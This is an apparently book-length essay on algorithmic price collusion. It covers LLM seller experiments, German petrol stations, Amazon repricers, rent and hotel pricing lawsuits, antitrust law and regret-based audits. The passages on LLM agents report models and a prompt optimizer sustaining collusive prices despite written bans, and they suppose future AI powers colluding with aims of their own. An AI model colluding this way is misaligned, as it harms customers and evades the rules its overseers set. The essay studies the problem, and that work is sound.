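Firms increasingly let software rewrite their prompts to improve results. In Tian (2026), *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, language models act as sellers in several two-seller markets. After each round of tests, another language model, the optimizer, reads the markets' records and revises the advice that both sellers receive. Tian forbade it to use the advice as a secret channel between the sellers. After three revisions, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its share of the monopoly profit. The new advice included keeping a stable discount relative to each other and avoiding identical prices. It also worked in markets whose records the optimizer had not read.

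The revisions made the collusion more orderly but did not significantly change total profit. The two sellers also shared one set of advice, which the optimizer wrote after seeing both sellers' records, as if rival shops had hired the same consultant. A firm that revised its own prompt to increase only its own profit might end up with advice to undercut its rival.

Instructions can also push prices down. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, the average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, far below the competitive price and barely above the cost of $1. The sellers weren't competing in the usual sense, since either could have earned more by raising its price. A firm would have little reason to use a prompt that eliminated nearly all its profit. Keppo and colleagues point out that an outsider would find it hard to check which prompt a firm was using. Lee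 describes another experiment in which a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did.

The information a seller receives may matter as much as the wording of its instructions. In the standard test market, Bichler and colleagues found that hiding the rival's prices and replacing the detailed history with a summary each roughly halved the increase in prices. Doing both reduced it further. Asking the model for a range of prices with probabilities instead of a single price made little difference on its own. When they combined all three changes with less frequent decisions, prices rose only 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

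Hiding prices from one seller was less effective when the other was a language model that still saw everything. The seller without price information could tell from its own sales that high prices were profitable. It raised its own prices as its rival did and earned 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds. This was a single run, but it shows how a well-informed seller can lead a less informed one to a high price.

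### Whose goal the sellers pursue

All these sellers tried to make money because a prompt told them to. A model could not keep what it earned, and nothing happened to it if it lost money. The prompt also set how much the sellers valued future profits, and when Keppo and colleagues lowered this discount factor from 0.95 to 0, two colluding sellers began to compete. People who choose the instructions for a pricing system can therefore influence whether it colludes.

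AI powers with aims of their own would not be given a number in a prompt for how much the future matters. If they expected to last a long time, they might be more patient than any seller in these experiments. They might also want something that people can't give them, and then offering people better terms would gain them nothing. The simulated customers are a formula and can't organize or switch to a new seller, so the experiments are little evidence of what people could do in response.

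The models were also mostly small or old. Lee used the cheapest ones on offer, and Deshpande and Jacobson used GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Stronger models might find profitable price cuts that these missed, or might punish such cuts more effectively. They might also notice, as the Gemini sellers apparently did not, that the seller holding the price up is the one losing money.

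## Whether pricing software has raised prices in real markets

Economists who study real shops usually don't know which program sets each price or what the competitive price would be, whereas researchers running a simulation know the first and can calculate the second. Firms rarely announce that they have bought pricing software, and those that buy it may differ from the rest in other ways. Even when prices clearly rise afterwards, the reason may be that the software predicts demand better, which could raise some prices without reducing competition.

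Rivals may also have bought the same program. This is like A and B handing their pricing to one consultant, who sees both sets of accounts and tells each to charge $10. The customers lose their $800, but this isn't tacit collusion, because the consultant coordinates the prices. In tacit collusion, A and B would use separate programs, and each program would stay at $10 because of how the other would respond to a cut. Evidence that a shared adviser can raise prices is therefore a poor guide to whether independent rivals, including AI powers, would reach an understanding.

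### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change immediately to a government office, which passes it on to apps and navigation systems so that drivers can find cheap fuel. Pricing software can use the same data to track rival stations' prices. Such software became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied its effect on stations' margins, the gap between the retail price and the wholesale cost.

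Nobody had published a list of the stations that bought the software, so Assad and her co-authors inferred which ones had adopted it from how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the co-authors, describe the method in a short article that is also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For each station, they found the week when each of four measures changed most sharply: how many times a day it changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifts came within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations met this test. Some of them may have changed for other reasons, but most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software.

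Comparing adopters directly with other stations could mislead, because an unusually good manager might both buy the software and earn higher margins. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A headquarters that helps pay for the software makes adoption more likely at all its stations, however good their managers are. This method would fail if the headquarters that bought the software also changed their pricing policies in other ways at the same time.

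The estimates changed as the researchers revised the study. The table compares a January 2021 working paper by Assad and colleagues with the version Clark and Ershov summarized shortly before its publication.

| | January 2021 working paper | Version accepted for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Measures used to detect adoption | Three | Four |
| Stations classed as adopters | About 30% | About 20% |
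| Average rise in margins after adoption | About 9% | About 15% |
| Rise where every local station adopted | About 38% (two stations) | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

The last figure has also varied. Ershov put it at 30% in a July 2024 talk announced by the Marketing Science Institute (2024), and a 2020 draft gave nearly 30%. The figures follow the same pattern in the 2021 and 2024 versions.

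The key comparison is with stations that have no rival in their postcode, and so nobody to collude with. If the software raised margins by predicting demand or costs better, it should have raised margins at these stations too. In the 2021 working paper, their average margins did not change significantly after adoption, and their highest prices fell. Margins at stations with rivals nearby rose by about 0.9 cents a litre.

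In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software. When both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre and prices by 4 cents, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. The published study also covers places with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

According to the working paper, margins did not start to climb until about a year after both stations had adopted the software. The paper's data end in December 2018, so for a pair that adopted in mid-2017, the data include only about six months of higher margins. Assad and her co-authors think margins took that long to rise because the programs were learning not to compete, as Calvano's Q-learning programs did. But at one price an hour, Calvano's programs would have needed 97 years, so if the German software learned to collude, it learned about a hundred times faster.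 That may be possible, since commercial programs start by training on past prices and sales.

Stations also responded to each other differently once both in a pair had adopted pricing software. Each became more likely to respond to the other's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. The timing of these changes fits the rise in margins. The changes also fit Chamberlin's view of why a seller doesn't cut its price when its rival is sure to match the cut.

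This evidence doesn't rule out the possibility that rival stations used the same program. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one vendor, a2i Systems. Two stations in the same town may well have bought the same program, and a program serving both would also raise margins only where both had adopted it. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that they can't see which software each station uses, and they call for competition authorities to conduct a census of it. The year's delay fits learning somewhat better than coordination that a vendor built in from the start, but a shared program might also need a year of both stations' data.

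Germany has since limited stations to one price rise a day, at noon. Economists at ZEW Mannheim and DICE, a competition institute in Düsseldorf, compared about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change. Daily price peaks fell from seven or eight to one, but margins rose, especially on gasoline. The study is too short to settle much, but it suggests that limiting how often stations can raise prices does not by itself bring back competition. The fixed hour may even have given stations a common signal for raising prices, as Thursdays did in Perth.

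### Sellers on Amazon who reset the price

Many merchants on Amazon use simpler programs, called repricers, that follow fixed rules such as staying a cent below the cheapest rival. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* compares prices before and after merchants start using them. Merchants who adopted a repricer cut their prices by about 17%, and prices in their markets fell by about 10%, so customers gained at this stage.

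The companies that sell repricers then developed what Musolff calls resetting strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that rivals will follow. Suppose A's and B's programs have undercut each other down to $2.02. A's program jumps to $10. B's program, which is set to stay a cent below A, jumps to $9.99, and the undercutting starts again from there. A loses sales only until B's program reacts. BP spent years getting its rivals in Perth to follow its price increases, but a repricer that always prices just below its rival follows automatically.

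When one merchant adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, rivals' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%. If the market price of a $20 item had first dropped to about $18.07, as a separate estimate implies, this rise would bring it back up to about $20.13. The two estimates come from different events, however, and may not apply to the same products.

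Musolff's model predicts that the average price over a cycle will equal the monopoly price, so the peaks would be above it. He concludes that prices could rise substantially if merchants keep using the current tools. But price cycles are still fairly rare, even in his sample, which includes only products where at least one merchant used a repricer.

A resetting strategy works on any rival whose program automatically follows price increases, even if the two sellers use different companies' software. The Amazon cycles are therefore better evidence than the German margins of tacit coordination between separate programs. The coordination is crude, because the repricers follow rules that people wrote and don't learn to punish anyone. A merchant could stop the cycle by setting a program never to follow an increase, but would then earn almost nothing because prices would stay at the bottom.

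Fisher (2025), writing for the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stricter competition law, argues that such software lowers prices only briefly before higher prices follow. Musolff's results support this where merchants use resetting strategies. Fisher also reasons that vendors sell the tools as ways to increase revenue, so the tools can't lower prices in all conditions. But a seller can increase its revenue by cutting its price if it wins enough of its rivals' customers, as A did when it earned $799 at $9.99. One firm's gain from its software is therefore weak evidence about what happens to customers.

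Software can also lower prices when sellers stop competing over a cost that customers end up paying, such as advertising. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) study programs that set both prices and advertising bids. If the programs keep their bids low, each sale costs the merchant less, and part of the saving can reach the customer. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, prices end above the competitive level when shoppers compare many products and below it when they compare few, and shoppers on Amazon typically scan about 15.

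Zhao and Berman also find evidence of this benefit in Amazon data. But according to Zhao's slides, they inferred how much sellers in each category used algorithms from how closely prices moved together. Prices can also move together because costs do, so this is a weaker measure of adoption than the one in the German study.

### When one seller is faster than the other

Prices can also rise just because one seller reacts faster than another. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows this with a model in which sellers have no understanding with each other and make no threats, and with data on how often online retailers change their prices.

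In the earlier example, two sellers' goods cost nothing to make, and a seller that raises its price by a dollar loses ten customers, five of them to its rival. At the competitive price of $6.67, each earns $444. If A can change its price every hour and B only once a week, A will quickly respond to any price B sets with its own best price, which is $5 plus a quarter of B's price. When B cuts its price by a dollar, A cuts by 25 cents and wins back some of the customers B would otherwise have taken, so B has less to gain from a low price.

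B's best choice is $7.14, and A's best reply is $6.79. B now earns $446 and A earns $460. Both prices are above the competitive level and both sellers are better off, but A is only picking its most profitable price each time, not punishing B. The result would be the same if B set its price only once. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay, 2022) treats this as a harm to consumers that can arise in a competitive market.

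To test the idea, Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices of over-the-counter drugs at five large online retailers. Each retailer changed its prices at its own regular interval. In a 2021 version of their paper, they report that for the same products, retailers that repriced daily charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and those that repriced weekly charged about 30% more. This matches the model, in which the slower seller charges more. But the slower retailers may also have had more loyal customers or better service, and a price gap between retailers is weaker evidence than a price change after a retailer adopts new technology.

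Rivals that use the same vendor can still reprice at different speeds. In a letter to the British competition authority, MacKay and Brown describe a company that offered repricing within 90 seconds for $249 a month, or hourly repricing for $79 a month.

Their theory doesn't easily explain the German results. A petrol station with software should have changed prices faster than a neighbor without it, so margins should have risen where only one of two stations adopted it, but they didn't. Perhaps the advantage was small, because German stations already changed prices several times a day. However, an early version of the model also allows prices to rise when both sellers use simple rules that respond to each other's prices. The German pairs may therefore have ended up with rules that matched price cuts, without learning to punish.

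### One program for rival landlords

In American rental housing, researchers know which pricing program each landlord uses. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, examine software that recommends rents to apartment management companies. They searched conference surveys, press releases and social media for companies that had adopted it, and matched those companies with yearly rents and occupancy in the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019 their data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments, about a third of them priced with the software.

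Two programs, RealPage's YieldStar and Rainmaker's Lease Rent Options (LRO), dominated the market until late 2017. YieldStar used rent data from many landlords to estimate how renters react to prices. Managers reportedly accepted 80% to 90% of its recommendations.

Calder-Wang and Kim distinguish two ways pricing software could change rents. It could help a landlord notice changes in demand sooner, which they call responsive pricing. Or it could recommend the rents that would maximize its users' combined profits, as if they were one company. They test the two explanations in three steps.

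The first test is how rents change in a recession. A landlord who responds quickly cuts rents when demand falls, while a coordinated group would charge more than other landlords in good times and bad. In the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software had lower rents and fewer empty apartments than similar buildings without it. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they had higher rents and more empty apartments. The software therefore helped landlords follow the market, and renters gained from it during the recession.

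The higher rents in the recovery fit both explanations, so Calder-Wang and Kim next compare neighborhoods where different shares of buildings used the same program. If landlords were only responding faster, rent and occupancy in their buildings should rise or fall together as more landlords adopted the program. If they were coordinating, rents should rise and occupancy fall, because a larger group has less to fear from outsiders who charge less. In neighborhoods where more buildings used the same program, its users charged more and had more empty apartments. Unusually high costs in those neighborhoods could also produce this pattern.

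For the third step, Calder-Wang and Kim estimate how renters in ten cities choose among apartments. They use this to calculate what each building must cost to run, first assuming that each owner maximizes its own profit and then assuming that users of the same program maximize their joint profit. If an assumption is right, the costs calculated from it should not depend on things that affect only how much competition a building faces. By this test, joint profit was the better explanation for users of the same program, for both YieldStar and LRO. The difference in rent between the two assumptions came to about $25 a month per apartment. If that difference applies to all 4.2 million apartments that use the software across the country, renters pay about $1.3 billion a year more. Calder-Wang and Kim's own estimate is about $1.5 billion.

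Whether the software recommended competitive or joint rents depends partly on how sensitive to price its formula assumes renters are. *The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing in Rental Housing* (2024), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, takes its figures for this sensitivity from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. When a typical building raises its rent by 1%, it loses 4.79% of its tenants, many of them to nearby buildings. When all buildings raise rents by 1%, they lose only 1.93%. A landlord's most profitable margin, as a share of the rent, is one divided by this sensitivity. If an apartment costs $1,000 a month to provide, the most profitable rent for a single building is about $1,264. If one program set the rents of a quarter of all apartments and used a sensitivity a quarter of the way from 4.79 to 1.93, the rent would be about $1,325.

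The Council of Economic Advisers used this kind of interpolation to estimate how much coordination costs renters. The estimate covers only the harm from coordination, not any gain from better pricing, as the Council's staff acknowledge in the accompanying article. It also relies on Calder-Wang and Kim's figures, so it does not independently confirm their finding.

Pooled data could also change rents without coordination. If landlords learn from one another's data that demand is strong, each may raise its rent for its own benefit. In the preliminary paper *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) propose a way to distinguish this effect from coordination. They calculate which rents landlords could reach by acting alone, whatever information the software might have given them. Landlords would need some threat of punishment to sustain rents beyond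 that range.

Another objection, made by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol in work cited by an article on the payments news site PYMNTS, is that landlords have little to gain from coordinating when their buildings are nearly full. If B has only two empty apartments, A's tenants have almost nowhere to go when A raises its rent, so A can charge a high price on its own. This could explain why the estimate is only $25, and it would mean that landlords charged high rents mostly for reasons other than coordination.

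Calder-Wang and Kim stress that they can't see inside the software and have not detected any act of coordination. Their finding is that rents look as if the users of each program had maximized their profits together. If so, the program did what the consultant did for A and B, and the result belongs with explicit cartels more than with tacit collusion. (Lawsuits over rental and hotel software turn on whether the law sees it that way.)

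The study contains one test of tacit collusion, because the two programs were rivals of about equal size. Calder-Wang and Kim found no statistically significant evidence that users of YieldStar coordinated with users of LRO. This doesn't prove that there was no coordination, but it differs strikingly from their result for landlords using the same program. Many landlords had apparently come to behave like two sellers, and those two sellers seem to have competed. Many AI agents running on a few models might similarly behave like a few players.

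After RealPage bought LRO in December 2017, more than 95% of the landlords who used such software were its customers. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect of the purchase on rents or occupancy in the following year, apparently because RealPage kept the two programs and their data separate.

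## Whether law can stop collusion that involves no agreement

American antitrust law is unlikely to punish rivals who reach the same high prices using separate pricing programs, though landlords who shared a program have faced years of lawsuits. The main statute, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts take those words to require an agreement among sellers, so charging a high price is not illegal in itself.

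Sellers who fix prices seldom put it in writing, so plaintiffs usually have to prove the agreement from indirect evidence. Sellers who raise their prices at about the same time may each have decided alone, so plaintiffs must also show "plus factors". In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and nearby states, lists three: a motive to fix prices, conduct that goes against a seller's own interests in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances.

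In an oligopoly, a motive to keep prices high and a failure to undercut rivals prove little. A and B both have a motive to keep the price at $10, and each avoids cutting it because the other would respond. A judge who treated those facts as proof of an agreement would condemn every seller who behaves as Chamberlin predicted. American courts don't do that, so a customer who sues A and B needs further evidence, such as an exchange of confidential plans between them.

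### Turner and Posner on whether a ban could work

In *The Definition of Agreement Under the Sherman Act* (1962), the lawyer and economist Donald Turner made the classic argument that a seller who considers its rivals' reactions is only behaving sensibly, and that a court could not order it to stop. If a judge told a seller to ignore its rivals, the seller would have to act against its own interests, and nobody could check whether it had obeyed. If the judge told it to charge the competitive price, the court would have to work out the seller's costs and revise the price whenever they changed, as a price regulator does. Turner thought breaking up the companies made more sense.

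Richard Posner argued in *Oligopoly and the Antitrust Laws* (1969) that high prices do not follow automatically from having few sellers. Rivals need time to notice a price cut and respond, and the seller can profit in the meantime, so a seller that never cuts its price has made a choice. He compared raising a price to making an offer, which rivals accept by raising theirs. On this view, if A raises its price from $2 to $10 and B matches it, they have agreed without speaking, and courts could fine them without having to set prices.

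The theory of repeated games supports part of each argument. Staying at $10 is A's best reply if B would punish a cut, as Turner said. But charging $2 forever is also an equilibrium, so having few sellers does not force the price up. A large enough fine could make the high price unattractive. Suppose the authorities have a 1% chance each week of catching A and B. Each earns $400 a week from the high price, so the fine must exceed $40,000, or a hundred weeks' profit, to make collusion unprofitable. Fines of that size would do a lot of damage if a court mistook an ordinary markup for collusion.

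Posner later became a judge, and in 2015 he ruled in favor of four phone companies whose prices for text messages had risen together. He asked how a seller could know what price was safe if tacit collusion were illegal. The seller might have to prove that its price only covered its costs and a reasonable return, which would turn antitrust law into price regulation. Turner had made a similar objection.

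### The European test for mergers

European law also requires some contact between companies before it punishes them for coordinating. But when companies want to merge, the authorities can ask whether the merger would make tacit collusion likely, without having to show that anyone has done wrong. (American authorities consider this too.)

The leading European case concerned Airtours, a British tour operator that wanted to buy its rival First Choice. The purchase would have left three large companies selling short-haul package holidays in Britain. The European Commission blocked it in 1999 because it expected the three to hold back on the number of holidays they offered. In 2002 a European court overturned the decision and set out three conditions that the Commission has to prove:

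- Each company can see, quickly and precisely enough, what the others are doing.
- The others can punish a company that breaks the common line, so that it has a lasting reason not to.
- Competitors outside the group, newcomers and customers cannot upset the arrangement.

These conditions resemble those in the theory, where the lowest workable δ rises when sellers are slow to detect cheating or when a newcomer may enter. The court found that the Commission had proved none of them. Tour operators planned their capacity many months before the season, through many separate decisions about flights and hotels, so rivals could not easily see what any one of them was doing. By the time they noticed, it was late to add holidays of their own in response. Smaller operators and customers could also react.

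The test gives the authorities a way to prevent tacit collusion only when companies merge. It does not help customers who had few sellers to choose from at the start, or who were left with few because the others went out of business.

### RealPage and the limits of its settlement

American cases about pricing software depend on whether its users have agreed to anything. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage over its rent-setting software. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the landlords had agreed to share confidential data, and by using the software as RealPage designed it, they had also agreed to align how they set rents. The Department objected to "guardrails" that overrode the program's usual calculation and tended to push rents up, and to meetings where landlords discussed pricing strategies.

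The two sides announced a settlement in November 2025. Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported the judge's approval the following May. It did not require RealPage to admit wrongdoing, but it changed how the software works:

- With narrow exceptions, the program cannot use other landlords' confidential data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old and do not come from current leases. Its existing models cannot distinguish areas smaller than a state.
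- Any limit on rent cuts must apply equally to rent rises, and landlords must be free to reject a recommendation.
- RealPage cannot hold discussions among landlords about their pricing strategies, or about trends that it learns from confidential data.

The age limit should make it harder for landlords to police one another, because year-old data cannot reveal a rent cut in time for rivals to punish it. But the program can still use public data and each landlord's own records. Common Dreams quotes Hepner, a critic of the settlement: "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" Fisher (2026), in *Closing Costs*, also doubts that the terms will achieve their aims. Perlman (2026), in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, reports that the government told the court the terms fully resolve its concerns.

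Renters' own lawsuits against RealPage and about fifty of the largest apartment owners and operators ended with settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination through the software costs renters about $1.5 billion a year. If they are right, the settlements equal about a quarter of one year's cost. A settlement is a compromise between sides that both risk losing at trial, so the sum is not a good measure of how much harm the software did. But landlords who expected to pay back so little would have a weak financial reason to stop.

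### One hotel program and two rulings

Two federal appeals courts have considered hotel-pricing software that Cendyn now sells. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in August 2025, guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with one another to follow the software. They argued instead that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn had together raised room rates.

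The court rejected this because each contract left the hotel free to set its own rates. It compared the software to a market research firm. Several hotels might hire the same firm and learn that guests will pay for a late check-out, but each would still want to win the others' guests. It added that a hotel could lawfully choose the software even if it knew its rivals used it. In a footnote, the court left open a different result if Cendyn had shared one hotel's confidential information with the others, which the guests had not alleged. In April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

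In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, guests of six Atlantic City casino-hotels made that allegation. They said each hotel fed its private prices and occupancy into the program, which combined them with its rivals' data and recommended a rate to each hotel. The hotels allegedly accepted about 90% of the recommendations. Cendyn discouraged them from overriding the program except in "extreme circumstances" and scored them on how often they did. A trial judge dismissed the case, partly because the hotels had adopted the program at different times over fourteen years. On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit revived it, reasoning that what mattered was how the hotels used the program once they all had it.

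The judges also said they could think of no explanation other than collusion for the hotels keeping their rates high. Between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy allegedly fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by 22%. A casino-hotel has an extra reason to fill its rooms, because guests also gamble. Suppose a hotel can rent 80 rooms at $150 or 90 rooms at $130. The lower rate brings in $300 less from rooms, but if each guest loses $100 in the casino, the ten extra guests bring in $1,000 more.

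Tacit collusion could also explain the high rates. It is lawful and would not require the software to use any private data, so the allegation of shared data matters more to the case than the high rates do. The court quoted a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, who said that if a man named Bob couldn't lawfully collect every seller's confidential plans and tell each what to charge, an algorithm probably couldn't either. Bob does the same job as the consultant who advised both A and B.

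The guests still have to prove their allegations. Santoni (2026), in *Casinos Lose Bid For 3rd Circ. Redo In Room-Pricing Suit*, reported in October that the Third Circuit had refused to reconsider its decision. Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict that the Supreme Court might resolve. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in an article on Mondaq, considers the rulings largely compatible because the guests alleged different facts. The Ninth Circuit's footnote supports Arnold & Porter's reading.

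| How rivals come to charge high prices | Position under federal law |
|---|---|
| They agree on prices | Illegal, whatever their reasons |
| They give one program their private data and nearly always follow its advice | An appeals court has let such a claim go ahead |
| They separately buy one program that does not share their private data | An appeals court has rejected such a claim |
| Each uses its own program and watches public prices | Lawful without evidence of an agreement |

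The last row covers most of the tacit collusion in the earlier evidence, including Perth's petrol prices (if the retailers never spoke to each other), Calvano's Q-learning programs, and the language models that raised prices without exchanging messages. It also covers Amazon merchants whose separate repricers match one another's price increases. A ruling against Cendyn would not affect any of them.

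### What California and New York changed

In 2025 California passed a law on pricing algorithms, Assembly Bill 325. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, public or private, to influence prices or other terms. The law forbids anyone to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce others into adopting the prices it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start. Plaintiffs must show that an agreement is plausible, but their complaint need not include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

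New York's law covers only rental housing. It applies to software that collects data on rents, vacancies or leases from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends rents or lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on those recommendations counts as having agreed not to compete, even without contacting any other landlord. The law therefore reaches further than the federal cases.

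Neither law was written for a seller that runs its own program on information it can observe itself. Hartline and colleagues object more fundamentally to rules that try to stop algorithms from exchanging information, among which they count both state laws. They argue that programs cannot learn well without creating information about one another. If the programs of sellers A and B each adjust to their own profits until their prices tend to rise and fall together, A's program can treat its own next price as a clue to B's. A program that learns well will use that clue, although nobody has sent a message.

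Hartline and his co-authors prove that, for a broad class of learning programs, play in some games never settles into a pattern without such clues. They constructed those games for the proof, and they also mention research in which learning programs reach the competitive outcome in some pricing games. So the result is a good reason not to require algorithms to be completely independent, but it does not show that every restriction on shared data would keep prices from falling.

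### Auditing prices instead of looking for agreements

Hartline and his co-authors have proposed checking a seller's behavior directly. An auditor would take the prices and sales from a program's normal use and test statistically whether an honest learner could have produced them. The test rests on regret, which Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines as

regret = (profit from the best single price − actual profit) / number of rounds.

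The calculation assumes that the rival's prices would have stayed the same. Suppose A and B both charge $10 for a year. A earned $400 a week but would have earned $799 at $9.99, so its regret is the difference, $399 a week. If both charge $2, neither has any regret. A cannot defend itself by pointing out that B would have retaliated, because the calculation does not include B's response.

Well-designed learning programs have a known upper limit on their regret. One standard method charges a price more often the better it would have done in the past. If it can choose among k prices, earns at most h in a round and learns what every price would have earned, its expected regret after n rounds is at most

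2h × √(ln k / n).

With 15 prices and a maximum profit of $800, the limit falls below A's $399 a week after 44 weeks and reaches $83 a week after 1,000 weeks. An auditor would need to allow for bad luck and missing information, but a seller that keeps its price at $10 for years would be hard to mistake for an honest learner.

A stricter measure, swap regret, is how much more A would have earned by replacing each price it charged with the best alternative for those weeks. Suppose both sellers charge $10 for five weeks and $5 for the next five. A earns $2,750. Charging the best single price, $9.99, throughout would have earned it $3,995, a regret of about $125 a week. Replacing $10 with $9.99 and $5 with $4.99 would have earned it $5,490, a swap regret of $274 a week. The stricter test matters because a clever rival can manipulate some programs that pass the weaker one.

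The audit avoids the dispute over why learning programs charge high prices. Asker's programs would fail it at $8.34, although they had no way to threaten each other. The audit can also show which seller is responsible. In the earlier example, program A faced a rival, B, that charged $10 or $5 at random. A would pass because $9.99 was its best price. B would fail because it earned $150 a week on average and could have earned $798 by charging $9.98.

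But it would miss some harm. In the earlier example where A reprices every hour and B once a week, prices are above the competitive level, but B's regret is only about $2 a week, because A's prices have already adjusted to B's. An auditor also has to estimate how much a seller would have sold at prices it never charged, and what its goods cost. Sellers also have innocent reasons to give up immediate profit. A shop that starts with a low price to win loyal customers will show regret for not having charged more, so an auditor looking for collusion would have to concentrate on missed price cuts.

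The proposal partly answers Turner. A court could hardly order a manager to forget that rivals will retaliate, but it could order a company to use software that passes the test. Harrington has made a related suggestion, that the law forbid pricing programs that reward and punish rivals. Investigators could feed a program a hypothetical price cut and see how it responds, which they can't do with a manager's thinking. Either approach would need a rule against the conduct itself, since Section 1 still requires an agreement.

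### A written rule compared with a penalty

The law could also require companies to instruct their software not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) tested whether such an instruction works on language models that choose how much to produce. The study ran 90 simulations in each of three conditions, using several combinations of models. In the first, the models had no special rules. In the second, their prompt banned collusion. In the third, a monitoring program looked for signs of coordination and imposed penalties from a published list, which also explained how an offender could return to good standing.

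Severe collusion appeared in half of the runs without rules and in about one in eighteen of the runs with penalties. The written ban made no reliable difference. Keppo and his co-authors, by contrast, found that an instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices almost to cost, so a prompt's effect probably depends on the model, the market and the wording.

Penalties reduce the profit from holding back, which is the reason sellers collude. But enforcement was easy in the simulation, because the monitor could see what every seller produced and the market's rules determined the competitive amount. Real authorities usually have neither advantage, and they take years to act. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against relying on written instructions than evidence that a real regulator could stop collusion.

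### When an agreement among rivals protects outsiders

Competition can also harm outsiders, and an agreement to hold back may then help them. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models. This removed some choices, but the Commission expected the electricity savings and lower pollution to be worth more.

Rivals can use similar arguments to hide ordinary collusion. In 2021 the Commission found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, and fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million. Customers and people who breathed the air would have gained if one company had broken the agreement. Both cases involved an agreement about pollution, so a court has to look at what the rivals stopped doing to tell them apart.

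American courts leave less room for such judgments. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from competing on price before a client had chosen an engineer. The society said price competition would lead to unsafe work. The court refused to consider whether that was true, because the Sherman Act assumes that competition benefits the public and does not let competitors decide otherwise.

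This bears on the calls in 2026 for AI companies to coordinate how fast they develop more capable systems. If several companies agreed to delay a product, customers would wait longer for it, but people at risk from unsafe systems might benefit. Legal scholars had already raised antitrust as an obstacle to such cooperation. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined tensions between competition law and cooperation on AI safety, and discussed ways to reduce them. For example, companies could ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan in advance, or limit their agreement to safety testing.

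They could also try to slow down without an agreement, each holding back only while it saw the others doing so. That would be tacit collusion for the benefit of outsiders, and American law generally does not prohibit such parallel conduct. Public appeals to rivals still carry some risk. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), American agencies argued in the software cases that an invitation to act together can establish a violation if competitors then behave as if they had accepted it, even without a direct agreement.

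A silent slowdown would also be hard to sustain because each company would fear that the others were secretly racing ahead. To trust one another, they would probably need to talk, share confidential information and let inspectors in, which would make the slowdown look more like an agreement. A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid this problem because the companies would be obeying the government, as A and B do when it forbids them to charge less than $6.

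## What the weaker party has that the rivals want

By colluding, A and B can take everything their customers would gain from buying, but they can't leave anyone worse off than someone who never enters either shop. This limit holds even without competition or a law against collusion, because the sellers profit only when customers choose to buy.

Customers must also be able to keep their money if they don't want to buy. Suppose A could take each customer's $10 by force, at a cost of c dollars per customer in guards, damage and risk. Selling at $10 earns A $8, since the good costs $2 to make. Robbery earns A 10 − c dollars because A doesn't have to supply the good. A will prefer selling only if c is above $2. If competition with B lowers the price to $2, customers keep more of their money when they buy, but selling earns A nothing, so robbery is profitable whenever c is below $10.

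A robber who plans to come back next year must leave a farmer enough to live on and seed corn to plant, or there will be no harvest to steal. Similarly, a strong party that needs people's work has a reason to keep them alive and fit, but it has no such reason if it wants only their land or electricity.

### Scarce workers after the Black Death

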